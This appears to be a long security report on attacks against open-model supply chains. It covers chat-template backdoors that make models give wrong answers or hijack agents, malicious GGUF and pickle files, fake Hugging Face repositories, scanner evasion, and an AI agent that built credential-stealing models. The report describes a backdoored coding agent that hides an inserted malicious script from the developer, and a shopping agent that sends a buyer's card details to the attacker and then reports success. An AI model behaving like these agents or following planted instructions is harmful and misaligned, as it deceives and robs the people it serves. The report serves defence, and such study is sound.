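Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, express the attack as a formula. T is the original template, T′ the altered one, m the conversation and mᵤ the latest user message in it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and an instruction π:

T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)) if τ appears in mᵤ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

The template puts π at the start of the prompt as a system instruction, ahead of the application's own. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds.

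When the trigger is absent, the malicious template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model behaves the same way with either one. A backdoor in the weights doesn't guarantee this, because poisoned training can also change how the model handles ordinary inputs.

Wang and colleagues' template adds an instruction to every prompt, such as "if the sentence contains a certain word, classify it as positive", and the model checks for the word. On text-classification tasks, this succeeded in up to 100% of trials, but a developer can find the instruction by printing any one prompt. The researchers tested six open models and three closed ones. Closed models run on their makers' servers, where a downloaded template cannot reach them, so those results show only that the models obey such an instruction.

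### How one added instruction changes the answers

Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu's research arm tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked factual questions and used the phrase "please answer precisely" as the trigger. When the phrase appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

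To separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the template, they tested all four combinations of the two, with 500 questions in each. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Template | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Altered | 95.8% | 7.2% |

Average accuracy across all 18 models fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger phrase to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Either one alone made little difference. The wrong answers were fluent and hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

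In another test, the altered template contained an instruction to include an attacker's web address in answers. Models followed it in 91% of cases when the instruction was to show the address openly, 81% when it was to hide the address in a comment and 68% when it was to encode it. No model produced the address without both the trigger and the altered template.

The researchers ran all 18 models on llama.cpp, a popular engine for running GGUF files. They also ran three of the models on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. These three models' accuracy under attack was between 2% and 10% on every engine. This is expected because each engine runs the same template and gives the model the same text.

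These success rates mainly measure how well a model follows instructions, because the template only delivers an instruction that the model must then carry out. Within the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack. Llama 3.2 1B answered 19.2% of questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B only 0.2%. Qwen3-4B resisted best, answering 67.6% of questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues argue that more capable models will be easier to exploit in this way, though they acknowledge they haven't shown a causal link. All 18 models came out in 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how the strongest open models of late 2026 would respond to an instruction to mislead their users.

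### A shopping agent and a coding agent

The same kind of instruction can also direct an agent's actions, which may do more harm than a wrong answer. Fogel and colleagues ran Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates websites, on an altered version of Qwen3-14B and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. Wording that appears on a checkout form triggered the instruction, so neither the attacker nor the user had to type anything unusual.

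In all four trials, the agent responded to the form by sending the researchers' server the buyer's name, e-mail address and postal address, and the full details of a fake card. It then completed the purchase and reported success. In three other trials, where the task never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

The researchers also altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran it in OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The trigger was a common request to get an application ready for release. In all five trials with that request, the agent did the work but also inserted a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server, and didn't mention the line in its explanation to the developer. When somebody opened the finished application, the script stole login data, including a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. In five trials without the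 request, the code was clean.

These tests show that the attack can work in real agent software, but there were too few trials to estimate how often it would. The tests used two different models, although the paper describes the tests as one file reaching two groups of victims through different triggers. A single template could contain both triggers.

### Results on two benchmarks

To get larger samples, Fogel and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack messages and travel, and normally tests prompt injection by hiding an instruction in an e-mail or web page. Agent Security Bench (ASB) gives an agent several legitimate tools and one malicious tool. In both, the researchers delivered the attacker's instruction through the chat template instead.

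| Model | AgentDojo, under attack | ASB, original template | ASB, under attack | ASB, under attack with instructional prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 33.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 17.5% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In AgentDojo, this share never exceeded 0.8% without the trigger. In ASB, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, often picked the malicious tool even with the original template, so its 33.5% is less striking.

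The hijacked agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks. In AgentDojo, Mistral-8B completed 35.0% with the original template and 15.7% under attack, and the other two models also did worse. A user might notice this, unlike the shopper whose order went through normally.

Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low AgentDojo rate to the way the model reasons before acting, and say the low rate isn't a safety property. In about 46% of its failures to carry out the attack, the model's reasoning addressed only the user's task and not the attacker's instruction. In another 28%, the model reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. In 15%, it tried to obey but garbled the attacker's account number, which consisted of repeated digits.

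Their explanation fits the last two groups well. It is less convincing for the first, because a model that stays on the user's task, for whatever reason, is harder to hijack. The comparison is also uneven, since the other two models received a ready-made tool command and Qwen3-8B did not. The researchers expect that such a command would have raised Qwen3-8B's rate substantially.

### Defences inside the prompt

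The researchers also tried four defences designed for prompt injection. AgentDojo's method, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. It had no measurable effect, because the attacker's instruction was in the system message, not the outside text. On ASB, two methods that set off or repeat the user's request lowered Mistral-8B's rate only slightly, from 83.0% to 78.7% and 82.0%.

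Instructional prevention tells the model to ignore instructions that would distract it from its task. It cut Mistral-8B's rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its harmless tasks. The defense reduced GPT-OSS-20B's rate less and did not help Qwen3-8B.

Defences of this kind don't remove the template's instruction, but the model reads the whole prompt, so other text in it can weaken the instruction's influence. Mistral-8B's result shows this, although Fogel and colleagues say that such defences cannot reach the instruction. A better-worded warning might weaken the influence without disabling the agent, but none of the tested warnings did.

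### The hub's checks and the platforms' replies

To test Hugging Face's security checks, the researchers uploaded several altered GGUF files and later removed them. They published a screenshot for one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, which shows a completed scan and no warning. The hub's scanners looked for known malware, unsafe pickles and similar technical dangers, but the file's template was plain text with ordinary Jinja2 logic. Wang and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's checks missed their altered templates. A language model asked to judge the templates caught only a small fraction.

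Pillar Security reported that an attacker can make the hub's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a malicious one.

The company told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how the site displays templates and not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the issue in future changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

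Neither answer is satisfactory, because few users will read a template. The PyTorch maintainers' 2021 answer about pickles had much the same problem. A hub could read the templates for its users. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in all of Hugging Face's GGUF repositories in April 2026, few enough for a small team to read every one.

### Two campaigns in November 2026

On November 26, 2026, a researcher who writes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face as part of Malspark, a security project. The next day, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, with 2,428 downloads in total.

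#### Mir2k: a hidden program that the template armed later

A GGUF file begins with a header and a list of settings, followed by a table that gives the position of every tensor, or block of weights, and then the weights themselves. A program that loads the file reads weights only from the positions in the table, so it ignores anything after the last tensor without warning. The Safetensors loader, however, rejects a file with such extra data.

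Mir2k put a Windows program in this unused space in two models advertised as "uncensored". It added half a megabyte of filler after the program in one model and compressed the program in the other, which made it harder for a scanner to recognise. The program was a remote access trojan called ollie. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report, it could steal browser passwords, record typing and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

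The account uploaded the models on November 22 and 24 with clean templates, so at first nothing in them would start the trojan. On November 26 it replaced both templates with versions that added a system message instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell code. Running that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed location, and the second searched all of the user's folders. The attacker had probably realised that many people keep their models outside that location.

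Users who downloaded a model before November 26 got the trojan but not the template that led to it. Later changes to the repository didn't affect their copies, so they were safe from the new instruction unless they downloaded the model again. Staying with a reviewed version would have avoided the malicious template, but a review of only the template would have missed the trojan.

#### timdedid: a false directive for agents

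The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) that contained no hidden program. If the user's message included "What is", its chat template added a false system directive instructing any agent with PowerShell access to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

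This template closely follows Fogel and colleagues' formula, but its trigger is so common that the directive would appear in a large share of conversations. That gives the attack more chances to work but also makes users more likely to notice something odd.

A model this small might not follow the hidden instructions reliably. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama, with one billion parameters, included the attacker's visible web address in only 39% of its answers, and running a script through a tool is harder than repeating an address.

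#### What still had to happen

Loading any of the five files did no harm by itself, unlike loading a malicious pickle. A Mir2k model could do harm only if the user copied the printed line and ran it on a Windows computer. A timdedid model could do harm only if the user ran it in an agent that could use PowerShell, the model followed the directive, and the agent was allowed to run the command.

Düzgün calls the 2,428 downloads "2400+ victims" in the title, but explains in the report that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Some of these must have come before the templates were made malicious, because the scan took place on the day of that change and the downloads were counted the next day.

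*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on November 28 that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, by which time the count had reached 2,807. On November 29, KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model still available in Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads, and confirmed from its fingerprint that the model file was the same.

The count of five repositories in 3.27 million includes only those that were online and detectable that day. *Canary*, an anonymous audit, reported 24 malicious templates among about 185,000 GGUF models. The two audits may have defined "malicious" differently, and some of the 24 could be researchers' demonstrations.

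### The older flaw that ran code

Chat templates had caused a different kind of security problem before. In May 2024 a researcher disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python. The package ran templates without a sandbox to restrict what they could do, so a malicious template could call Python functions and run commands on the computer.

Like the pickle in goober2, the template in that attack takes over the computer directly, regardless of what the model outputs or whether the user has given an agent any tools. Version 0.2.72 of the package fixed the flaw by restricting what templates can do. Düzgün notes that engines written in C++ run templates in a restricted environment without Python, so this kind of attack doesn't work there.

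The fix doesn't stop a template from adding an instruction, because legitimate templates also need to add text and check conditions. A fully updated engine would still run the Mir2k and timdedid templates as intended. These templates output only text, and the harm comes from what the model, the agent or the user does with it.

### Checking, replacing and rebuilding

A template is much easier to inspect than weights, because it is readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. A developer can use it to compare a volunteer's conversion with a trusted copy, but has to run it on the downloaded file itself, because the hub's page may show a different template.

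Many differences between a template and its original are harmless. Companies add their own system instructions, and volunteers repair faulty templates. Fogel and colleagues think a hub that blocked every altered template would raise too many false alarms. But a developer checking one model can read a short list of changed lines with little work. A checking tool on PyPI, the public site for Python packages, also compares a template with its original. When a check cannot run, the tool records it as not evaluated instead of reporting the file as clean.

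Fogel and colleagues also propose that hubs scan for templates that loop through the messages, look for specific words in the user's text and then add a system instruction. The timdedid templates fit this pattern, but the Mir2k templates seem not to, because they added their instruction to every conversation without looking for a trigger. A scanner would have to recognise them by other signs, such as the PowerShell code. An attacker who knows the pattern can also write the same logic in a form that the scanner doesn't recognise.

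Scanning an entire hub is feasible because a scanner can check templates without downloading the weights. A project listed on Ecosyste.ms searched public GGUF files for templates that could run code, downloading only the part of each file that contained the header and template.

Instead of checking whether the included template is safe, a user can also supply another one. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the engine a reviewed template when it starts, so that it ignores the one in the file. This would have disabled both campaigns' instructions. The replacement must match the format the model learned in training, or the model's answers may get worse. Any hidden program stays in the file, but it does nothing unless something extracts it.

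Düzgün's open-source tool, GGUF Radar, checks the template and looks for data after the last tensor without running anything. It can then build a clean file with the same weights, but this would not remove a backdoor trained into them. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old, and advised readers to look through its code and run it in isolation.

Switching to Safetensors would prevent the hidden program but not the hidden instruction, because models in that format also come with a chat template. The template is usually in a separate text file, which makes it easier to read, but the engine uses it in the same way.

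Defenders can use the template's privileged position too. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that strip false role markers from users' messages and label those messages as untrusted. With these templates and a safety-oriented system prompt, seven models refused an average of 73% of malicious requests, up from 61%. Results varied by model, and Llama 3.1 refused only 63% with both, compared with 73% with the system prompt alone. This defense protects only against hostile users, because anyone who controls the template can leave it out.

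Asking a person to confirm risky steps, as Hu and colleagues recommend for backdoored agents, could also have stopped the timdedid download if the user had read the request rather than approving it out of habit. The shopping agent is harder to protect this way because it needs the buyer's card details to do its job, but a rule that let the browser send data only to the shop would have blocked the theft.

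## Fake and machine-made model repositories, 2026

The Mir2k and timdedid models worked as language models, which helped hide what else they contained. An attacker who can win trust another way may not need a working model. In May 2026 a copy of an OpenAI project reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and stole the passwords of people who ran its files. In November an AI agent published fake models that stole keys, beginning with the agent's own.

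### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The account Open-OSS then published a Hugging Face repository with the same name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported on May 7 that the repository contained malware. It had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after the report.

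The attacker copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The attacker's only change was to add an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

`loader.py` began with decoy code that printed invented training results. It then called a function whose name suggested it checked the files for damage, but which instead fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The attacker could change that command without touching the repository, as with the VShell trojan. On Linux or a Mac, the command failed without an error message.

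On Windows it downloaded further scripts, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware. The last stage was an infostealer, a program that collects credentials and sends them to an attacker. It stole saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and it took screenshots. A stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login step. The malware did not persist after a restart, since one run was enough to take all of this. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

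HiddenLayer says the downloads and likes were almost certainly inflated. The clearest evidence is the user names of the 667 accounts that left likes. Of these names, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 consisted of an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer gives no comparable breakdown of the downloads, but 244,000 in 18 hours is nearly four every second. The files did harm only if someone ran them on Windows, so the number of victims is unknown.

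Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24. The repositories were named after well-known models, such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro", and contained a loader nearly identical to the one in the Privacy Filter copy, which fetched its command from the same address. The method had therefore been in use on the hub for almost two weeks before HiddenLayer reported the Privacy Filter copy. A list of known malicious files would not have linked that copy to anthfu's repositories, because the loaders had different fingerprints. HiddenLayer also found a possible link to an earlier attack on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages, but did not identify the attacker.

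### How a configuration file can start a program

The fake Privacy Filter depended on people running a file by hand. With `trust_remote_code=True`, a repository's Python code runs when a program loads the model, and Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how. The file `config.json` can contain an entry called `auto_map`, which links the standard loading commands in Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, to Python code in the repository. Loading such a model takes five steps:

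1. A program asks Transformers for a model by name.
2. Transformers downloads `config.json` and finds the `auto_map` entry.
3. If the program has set `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads the Python files listed there and imports them, which runs the code in them.
4. That code builds an empty model.
5. Transformers fills the model with the stored weights.

A malicious file can cause harm at step 3, before Transformers opens the weights. Safetensors makes only step 5 safe, so it doesn't prevent this.

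The option is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. But users have to switch it on to load a model with custom code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* tells users to be careful with such code even though the hub scans every repository for malware. It also recommends loading a specific commit, a saved version of the repository with its own identifier, in case the code changes later.

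For about six months, a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) let attackers run code on a victim's machine even with `trust_remote_code=False`. The security company Pluto Security found that one field in `config.json` could point to a repository of the attacker's choosing, and Transformers would download and run code from it. The repository that the victim loaded needed no Python files, so someone who checked it for code could have found none.

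Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, on March 4, 2026. Pluto Security says it affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the `kernels` package. The official record, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range seems more likely to be right, because the company identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code.

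### The agent that stole its own keys

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", supposedly a version of Meta's small Llama model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

The agent had prepared three ways to run the same kind of code: an `auto_map` entry, a pair of malicious pickle files, and a chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files, and Transformers' template sandbox blocks the chat template. On an up-to-date machine with both libraries at their default settings, only the `auto_map` entry could work, and only if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. Some model servers render templates without a sandbox and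 would still have been exposed to the chat template.

The code collected environment variables, which are settings that a server passes to its programs and often include passwords and keys. It also looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that a company's firewall would probably trust. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking their uploads.

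Fourteen seconds after the agent published the model, the code ran on the machine that had created it. The agent was testing its work in an environment that contained its own secrets, and the code uploaded them. The uploaded data included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. It showed that the agent was ARTEX, a system for offensive security work that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and that it was operating a phishing server and a pool of relays through other people's home connections. This is strong evidence that an agent did the work, but JFrog could not identify the person directing it, and it is unclear how much of the plan came from that person.

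The account next published nine malformed repositories to probe how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published "mistral-7b-utterance" under a new name. This repository had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for folders and database settings that suggest the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

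Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 were disguised as useful models. Nine were tests, and the names of the other two, "loot" and "lootrepo", suggest they were for stolen data. The work was careless in places, with Python files called `modeling_evil.py` and `configuration_evil.py`. Even so, in one afternoon the account went from a failed first attempt to a version that triggered no warning. A skilled person could do the same, but with an agent it takes little effort to keep trying.

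Agents can also attack the hub itself. In July 2026, one broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, starting with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Look-alike and abandoned names

A Hugging Face model's full name consists of an author name and a model name. Only the author name is exclusive, so anyone can publish a model called "privacy-filter". HiddenLayer describes the May attack as typosquatting, which normally means registering a name that differs from the real one by a typing error, as PoisonGPT's did. But "Open-OSS" sounds like a plausible open-source group rather than a misspelling of "OpenAI", so a tool that looks for near-identical spellings might well miss it.

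Attackers can also upload a fake under a model's name before the real model is officially released. The Mir2k account did this with the names of popular models, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026). Someone looking for the new model might then find only the fake, with no original to compare it with.

Even a name that was once genuine can become dangerous. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, describe research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, somebody else can register the same name and recreate its models. Programs that still ask for the old name then receive the new owner's files. What users notice depends on how the original owner left:

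| | Owner deleted the account | Owner moved the model to another account, then deleted the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Result of asking for the old name | An error | The real model, through an automatic redirect |
| Result after an attacker registers the name | The attacker's model | The attacker's model |
| What the user notices | The model is unavailable for a while | Possibly nothing |

The second case is more dangerous because the old name still works, so developers have no reason to update it. When the attacker registers that name, the registration silently overrides the redirect.

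Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. In each catalogue they found models whose authors were no longer on the hub. They registered an abandoned author name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under that name and deployed it through the service. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the online service through which programs use the model.

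Vertex AI puts a green check mark beside models that Google has verified as deployable. A model could keep this mark after its author's account was gone, because the mark showed whether the model would run and gave little indication of who now controlled the account name. Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks customers from deploying them.

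The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register. These projects were exposed, but the takeovers the researchers describe were their own demonstrations. The danger may last for years because the names appear in default settings, examples and documentation that nobody maintains.

They recommend requesting a model by specific commit as well as by name. A commit's identifier is a fingerprint of the repository's contents and history, so an attacker who recreates a deleted repository with different files cannot simply reuse it. The request should fail instead of returning the fake. A company can also keep its own copy of a model it has checked, which also keeps the model available if the author leaves. Neither precaution helps somebody whose first download is the fake, as in the Privacy Filter case.

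### Popularity and missing warnings

The likes and download count made the Privacy Filter copy look safer than an unknown model. At the end of November 2026, JFrog uncovered a much larger attempt to fake popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that the attackers created at least 3,501 fake Spaces, which are pages for demonstrating models, and 201 model repositories. They linked the Spaces to at least 1,559 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where their accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes.

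Account age was no better a guide. The attackers created all the Spaces on one day, but they used 175 Hugging Face accounts, most of which they had registered the year before. The campaign targeted players of the online game Roblox who wanted to cheat, so it doesn't show how often developers encounter fake models. But anyone who controls that many accounts could also use them to promote a model.

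The lack of a warning is also weak evidence, as the second November model showed. It means the hub's scanners did not recognise anything, and they may have had no suitable file to check.

A link from the real publisher is much better evidence than any of these. The fake model card linked to OpenAI's documentation, which may have reassured readers, but anyone can link to OpenAI. A user who followed the link to the model in OpenAI's announcement would have had no reason to end up at Open-OSS.

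### When an agent chooses the model

Suppose the wholesaler asks a coding agent to find and install a model that removes personal details from old invoices. An agent that searched Hugging Face on May 7 and sorted by popularity could have chosen the fake Privacy Filter. It would then have read the model card, which included the attacker's instruction to run `start.bat`. This would have been an indirect prompt injection, and the agent might have treated it as an ordinary installation step.

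If loading a model fails because it needs `trust_remote_code=True`, an agent trained to finish its task may just add the option. The agent's machine may also have keys in its environment variables, which the November code was built to steal.

Unlike most people, agents can read all the code in a repository in a few seconds. A capable model should flag a loader that fetches a command from a text-sharing site and runs it in a hidden window. This check would have missed the flaw that Pluto Security found, because the harmful code was in another repository. An attacker can also add comments to persuade the agent that the code is safe.

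All of this is inferred from how agents work. Nobody seems to have documented an agent picking a malicious model from a hub on its own, or measured how often agents would. ARTEX did load a malicious model, but it had made the model itself and nobody had deceived it. It lost its keys because it ran the code where they were stored. An honest agent that tries out an unfamiliar model on its own machine runs the same risk.

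Attackers have begun to target the places where agents get their software. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills (add-ons for agents) on ClawHub, a registry for users of the OpenClaw agent. Two of the 13 accounts involved published 533 of them. The campaign also used Hugging Face to distribute malware. The figure of 575 counts uploads and doesn't show how many of the skills were installed, or whether a person or an agent chose them.

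The wholesaler can limit the danger by having a person, rather than the agent, approve a short list of repositories at fixed commits. The agent could try out anything else in a container that holds no keys and cannot upload files. The wholesaler should enforce the list outside the agent, for example on a proxy server that all downloads pass through. If the rule is only in the prompt or in code the agent can edit, a persuasive model card might be enough to get the agent to bypass it.

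## How well scanners find dangerous model files

The absence of a warning on Hugging Face is hard to interpret without knowing what its scanners look for and how often they fail. A model scanner inspects a file for dangerous content without loading it. Hugging Face scans pickles with PickleScan, an open-source program that anyone can also run on a downloaded file.

### How PickleScan reads a pickle

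PickleScan reads a file's opcodes in order without executing them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub does this with a module from Python's standard library and extracts the name of every function or class that the file imports. PickleScan compares these names with lists of dangerous and safe ones. It marks the file as unsafe if it finds a dangerous name, and gives a milder warning if a name is on neither list.

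PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows the tool checking a model called "totally-harmless-model" and reporting that the model imports `eval`, the built-in function that runs text as Python code.

A scanner that looks only at the names of the functions a file imports can't tell how the file uses them. Harmless image-recognition models in the popular YOLO family import `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to rebuild the model. An attacker can use the same function to reach something dangerous, so the scanner has to flag both files or pass both.

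Hugging Face shows the imports next to each file so that users can judge for themselves. It warns that the scan is not foolproof, that it does not audit Python packages, and that it maintains its import lists on a best-effort basis.

### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions, which has to include every function an attacker might use. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that this is impossible, because the list would have to cover virtually every Python library. To demonstrate the problem, Trail of Bits uploaded a pickle file to Hugging Face that could load a different model from the internet in place of the original, and the site's scanners did not flag it.

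Fickling, Trail of Bits' own scanner, uses a list of permitted functions and flags everything else. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, import anything further or load another pickle. The company compiled a list for machine-learning models from 3,000 pickle files in the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories. Most of these files use the same few functions. In the company's own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

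*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result for clean files, with Fickling flagging 99.5% of them. The two tests used different lists. Qin and colleagues tested Fickling's default list, which permits little beyond basic Python types and so excludes functions that PyTorch models routinely need. Users have to switch on the list for machine-learning models.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared the scanners on 15 files that ran code through different functions, some notorious and some obscure. Fickling, which uses a list of permitted functions, flagged all 15, while PickleScan flagged 11 and ModelScan 7. But Fickling also flagged every one of 252 harmless files in the same study.

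### The hub's other scanners

Hugging Face checks every file each time someone changes a repository, and PickleScan's result is now one of several on a file's page. ClamAV, a free antivirus program, looks for known malware. It did not originally cover attacks in pickles, but Cisco announced that it can now detect dangerous code in .pt and .pkl files. Protect AI's Guardian also covers Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A companion Hugging Face page explains that JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds in a model because such code is often harmless. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which collects results from many antivirus programs, announced that its results would also appear on these pages.

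These scanners produce many warnings. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that Guardian had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, after scanning 1.41 million repositories. Zhao and colleagues had confirmed only 91 malicious models in half as many repositories, so most of Guardian's findings were probably risky features rather than attacks.

Using more scanners still leaves some malicious model files undetected. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined Keras and Skops, two formats whose developers presented them as safer ways to share models. It found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, and showed that an attacker could publish exploits that the hub's scanners would not detect. Keras's developers have since fixed the flaws in their format.

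### nullifAI: a damaged file that still ran

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. Each model's pickle began with a reverse shell, followed by damaged data.

PickleScan looked for dangerous functions only after checking that a pickle was valid. Python's loader doesn't validate the whole file first. It runs each opcode as it reads it, so the reverse shell has already started by the time the loader reaches the damaged part and stops with an error.

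ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a file. PickleScan gave the expected warning. When ReversingLabs damaged the pickle near its end, PickleScan reported an error but no dangerous function. Loading the damaged pickle also produced an error, but the pickle still wrote the text file.

The two uploaded models may have got past the hub because of their compression format rather than their damage. The uploader had used 7z instead of the ZIP format that PyTorch uses, and ReversingLabs thinks this is the likely reason PickleScan did not flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the 7z files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method.

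The company reported the models on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to detect dangerous functions in damaged pickles. Help Net Security concluded from screenshots of the repositories that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

The fix dealt with one mismatch between scanner and loader, but others remain wherever the two unpack files differently. Ali and Case tested ten files that varied the packaging or encoding of a malicious pickle. PickleScan and Fickling each caught three, and ModelScan caught two. The uploader of the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 used such a mismatch by packing the pickle in an older archive format that PyTorch can still open. None of the hub's scanners flagged the model.

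### Scans that end without a verdict

A scanner should clearly report when it cannot read a file, and users should not treat the absence of a warning as approval. PickleScan returns different codes for a clean file, a malicious file and a failed scan. A company that automatically blocks files only when the code means "malicious" will let through files whose scans failed. On the hub, a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or its scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

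Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based model files in Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these files, 685 (about 7%) had no valid scan result, including one in a repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

Published accuracy figures can hide such failures. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of artificial files that they had built at eBay, each group known to be malicious or harmless. ModelScan made no mistakes on the 67 groups where it returned a verdict, but it returned none on the other 68, of which 48 were malicious. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, returned a verdict on every group and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Many of the harmless files were deliberately saved in unusual ways,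 so users would probably see a lower rate of false alarms.

Running both scanners and rejecting any file that either one flags would not have helped here, because ModelScan found nothing that ModelAudit had missed and the 60 false alarms remained.

### How DITTO judges a function by its use

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to establish what a pickle does with the functions it imports. It works in four steps:

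1. It starts the loading function that the user would normally use, such as PyTorch's, and lets it unpack the file. DITTO takes over just before the pickle runs, so both read the same pickle.
2. It imitates the pickle machine, including its stack. It carries out routine opcodes, but for a function that is not on PyTorch's list of safe ones, it puts a placeholder on the stack instead. If the pickle then calls that function, or uses its result, DITTO records the call and its arguments in another placeholder without running anything.
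3. It works backwards from the risky operations and keeps only the steps they depend on.
4. It gives these steps to a language model, which judges whether they serve to rebuild the model or do something else.

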